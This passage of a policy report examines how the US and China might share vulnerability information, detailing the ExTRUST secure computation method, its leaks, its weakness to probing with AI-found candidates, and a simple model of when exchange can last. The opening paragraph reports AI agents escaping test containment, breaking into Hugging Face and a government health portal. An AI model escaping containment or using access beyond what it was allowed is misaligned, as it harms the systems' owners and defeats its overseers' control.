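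Sharing ways to keep a model contained during tests would be easier. VOA's article cites the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and an Australian report that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health data portal. Both countries would benefit if their testers knew how such agents got out. Testers could describe the gap in containment, such as an open internet connection, without publishing the methods the agents used once outside. But some escapes would depend on an unfixed flaw in a product, and testers would have to tell its maker before sharing that flaw.

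#### Details of unfixed flaws

A government that wants a flaw fixed can report it to the product's maker, so it has no good reason to describe it to its rival. But the two governments may sometimes be keeping the same flaw secret, in which case neither gains as much from secrecy as it thinks. They would have difficulty identifying these shared flaws without showing each other their lists of undisclosed flaws.

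### Comparing secret lists with ExTRUST

*EXTRUST*, a 2023 paper by Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany, proposes a way for states to find the flaws that more than one of them holds. The method uses secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a result from their private data without showing that data to one another.

The calculation works on data split into pieces that look random. To hide a bit, for example, a state can keep a random bit and send the other state a 1 if the random bit differs from the hidden one and a 0 if they are the same. The other state receives 0 and 1 equally often, whatever the hidden bit is. The states' computers can combine such pieces to compare two numbers without either state seeing the other's number.

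ExTRUST then works as follows:

1. Each state describes every flaw it holds in a standard form, giving the product, the class of mistake and the name of the faulty function. It converts the description into a hash and attaches two random codes, one for "match" and one for "no match".
2. The states settle on a common list length. A state with fewer flaws fills up its list with random dummy entries, and each state sorts its list.
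3. The joint computation checks the sorting and merges the lists, still hidden, so that identical flaws end up next to each other.
4. It compares each entry with its neighbours. If one is identical, it releases the entry's "match" code. Otherwise it releases only the "no match" code.
5. It shuffles the codes and shows them to every state. Only the state that created a code knows which flaw it belongs to.

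Suppose State A holds flaws 1, 2 and 3, and State B holds flaws 3 and 4:

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws held | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 4 |
| List submitted | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 4, dummy |
| Merged list, visible to neither | 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, dummy | 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, dummy |
| Result | Match for 3 | Match for 3 |
| Flaws still hidden from the other state | 1, 2 | 4 |

Both states would then consider disclosing flaw 3. ExTRUST cannot force them to, but either state can tell the maker without the other's consent, and a patch would end the secret for both. In the earlier retention model, a match means the rival has already found the flaw, which removes much of the uncertainty about rediscovery.

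#### Speed

Reinhold and colleagues first built a prototype on a blockchain, a shared record of which every participant keeps a copy. They rejected it for real use because a state could guess descriptions of flaws, hash them and check the results against its own copy without anyone noticing.

For the joint computation, they estimated running times with a random circuit of the same size. They did not compare real lists of flaws. They used five servers and simulated the delays of a long-distance network:

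| Most flaws any state submits | 2 states | 5 states | 15 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 minutes | 14 minutes | 146 minutes |
| 500 | 4 minutes | 31 minutes | 314 minutes |
| 1,000 | 7 minutes | 49 minutes | 492 minutes |

These times are short enough that states might run the comparison daily or weekly. If the running time grows in line with the paper's formula for circuit size, two states could compare lists as long as Anthropic's 37,966 AI-found candidates in about six and a half hours, provided the servers had enough memory.

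#### Missing and mismatched entries

ExTRUST has no way to check that a state submits every flaw it holds. If State A leaves out flaw 3, neither state gets a match, and State B may wrongly conclude that nobody else has the flaw. A match is therefore much stronger evidence than no match. States would have the most reason to leave out their most valuable flaws, so the comparison might mainly remove the ones they value least.

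Two states can also describe the same flaw differently. In the FreeBSD case, one analyst might classify the mistake as a missing length check and another as a write past the end of a buffer. The hashes would differ completely, so ExTRUST would find no match. Matching is also harder for closed-source products, because outsiders often cannot see the original function names.

More detailed descriptions make it less likely that two different flaws look the same, but more likely that two descriptions of the same flaw differ. Reinhold and colleagues prefer to miss some matches, because states would soon abandon a system that led them to give up flaws their rivals did not have. They leave it to future work to test whether experts describe the same flaw in the same way, so nobody yet knows how many real matches ExTRUST would find.

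#### What a match reveals

When only two states take part, each learns from a match that the other holds the flaw. State B could then search its networks for signs that State A had used flaw 3, and might find an operation that had gone unnoticed for years. Each state would also have a reason to use the flaw heavily before the other disclosed it.

Including more states would better hide which ones hold a flaw. If five states took part, a match for the United States would show that at least one of the other four held the flaw, but not which. The paper also describes a version that reports a flaw only if certain named states hold it, such as China and the United States. That version would remove this protection for the two states that probably need it most.

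The design can also reveal the length of a state's list, because the states calculate the length of the longest list before they start. With two states, the one with the shorter list would learn exactly how many entries the other had submitted. They could avoid this by fixing a length in advance, such as 500, and padding their lists with dummy entries.

#### Probing with an AI finder

A state could also submit flaws it had only guessed at, to find out what its rival holds. Reinhold and colleagues discuss such guesses for their blockchain prototype but not for the joint computation. In the joint computation, a state cannot test guesses secretly on its own computers, but nothing seems to stop it from submitting them as ordinary entries. The analysis of their design that follows is this report's own.

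Blind guessing would rarely work. For a program with 50,000 functions and about 500 classes of mistake, there are 25 million possible descriptions of a flaw. If the states capped lists at 1,000 entries, each state could test only 1,000 descriptions, because ExTRUST does not let it withdraw old entries to make room.

An AI finder can make much better guesses. Suppose State A submits 1,000 AI-found candidates, and five of them are among the 50 flaws State B keeps secret. Each state learns that the other knows about those five, but State B learns nothing about the other 995. The exchange is lopsided because State A needs little effort to find its candidates and doesn't even have to check that they are real, while State B may have built operations around the five flaws.

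A much lower cap would help. If each state could submit only 50 entries, State A would have to choose its candidates carefully, because every guess would take a place that a real flaw could fill. The states could also require proof that each entry was a real flaw, but ExTRUST has no such step, and the proof would have to avoid revealing the flaw. Probing would be less one-sided if both states had equally good AI tools for finding flaws. At present, the strongest models are American, so China would have more reason to refuse to take part.

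### Whether the incentives allow any exchange

Pessimists can argue that even the most limited exchange helps an opponent. Each government benefits from vulnerabilities in the other's networks, and a notice that gets Chinese ministries to patch faster makes an American spy's work harder. The receiver gains even if it sends nothing useful back. Officials who passed information to a rival could also face criticism at home if an attack followed. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

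The main counterargument is that the two countries have common enemies. WannaCry hit British hospitals and Chinese petrol stations with the same exploit. American officials fear that bad actors will use AI-found flaws against banks, hospitals and energy networks, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). China has the same kinds of institutions, often running the same software. A worm that spreads through unpatched Chinese computers can also reach American ones, so a country that shares a finding may benefit when the other installs a patch.

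A simple model helps to show when an exchange could last. Suppose that in each round both governments send a warning, which costs the sender *x* and is worth *g* to the receiver. The chance that politics leaves the exchange in place for another round is *s*. If both keep sending, each expects to gain

(*g* − *x*) / (1 − *s*)

A government that takes the other's warning but sends none gains *g* once, after which the other stops too. Continuing is better if

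*s* > *x*/*g*

Suppose a warning is worth 4 to the receiver. If the sender loses 1 by sharing a fix notice, the exchange can last if it has at least a 25% chance of continuing after each round. If the sender loses 3 by sharing details of an unfixed flaw, that chance must be at least 75%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an unstable relationship might support fix notices and nothing more ambitious.

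In the model, each government notices when the other stops cooperating. In practice, silence might only mean that there was nothing to report. Each government could partly check this by comparing the notices it receives with attacks that private companies later make public. If companies found that criminals had been attacking Chinese hospitals for weeks and Chinese officials had sent no notice, US officials would have reason to ask why. They still could not tell whether Chinese officials had missed the attacks or kept quiet because China's own hackers were using the same flaw.
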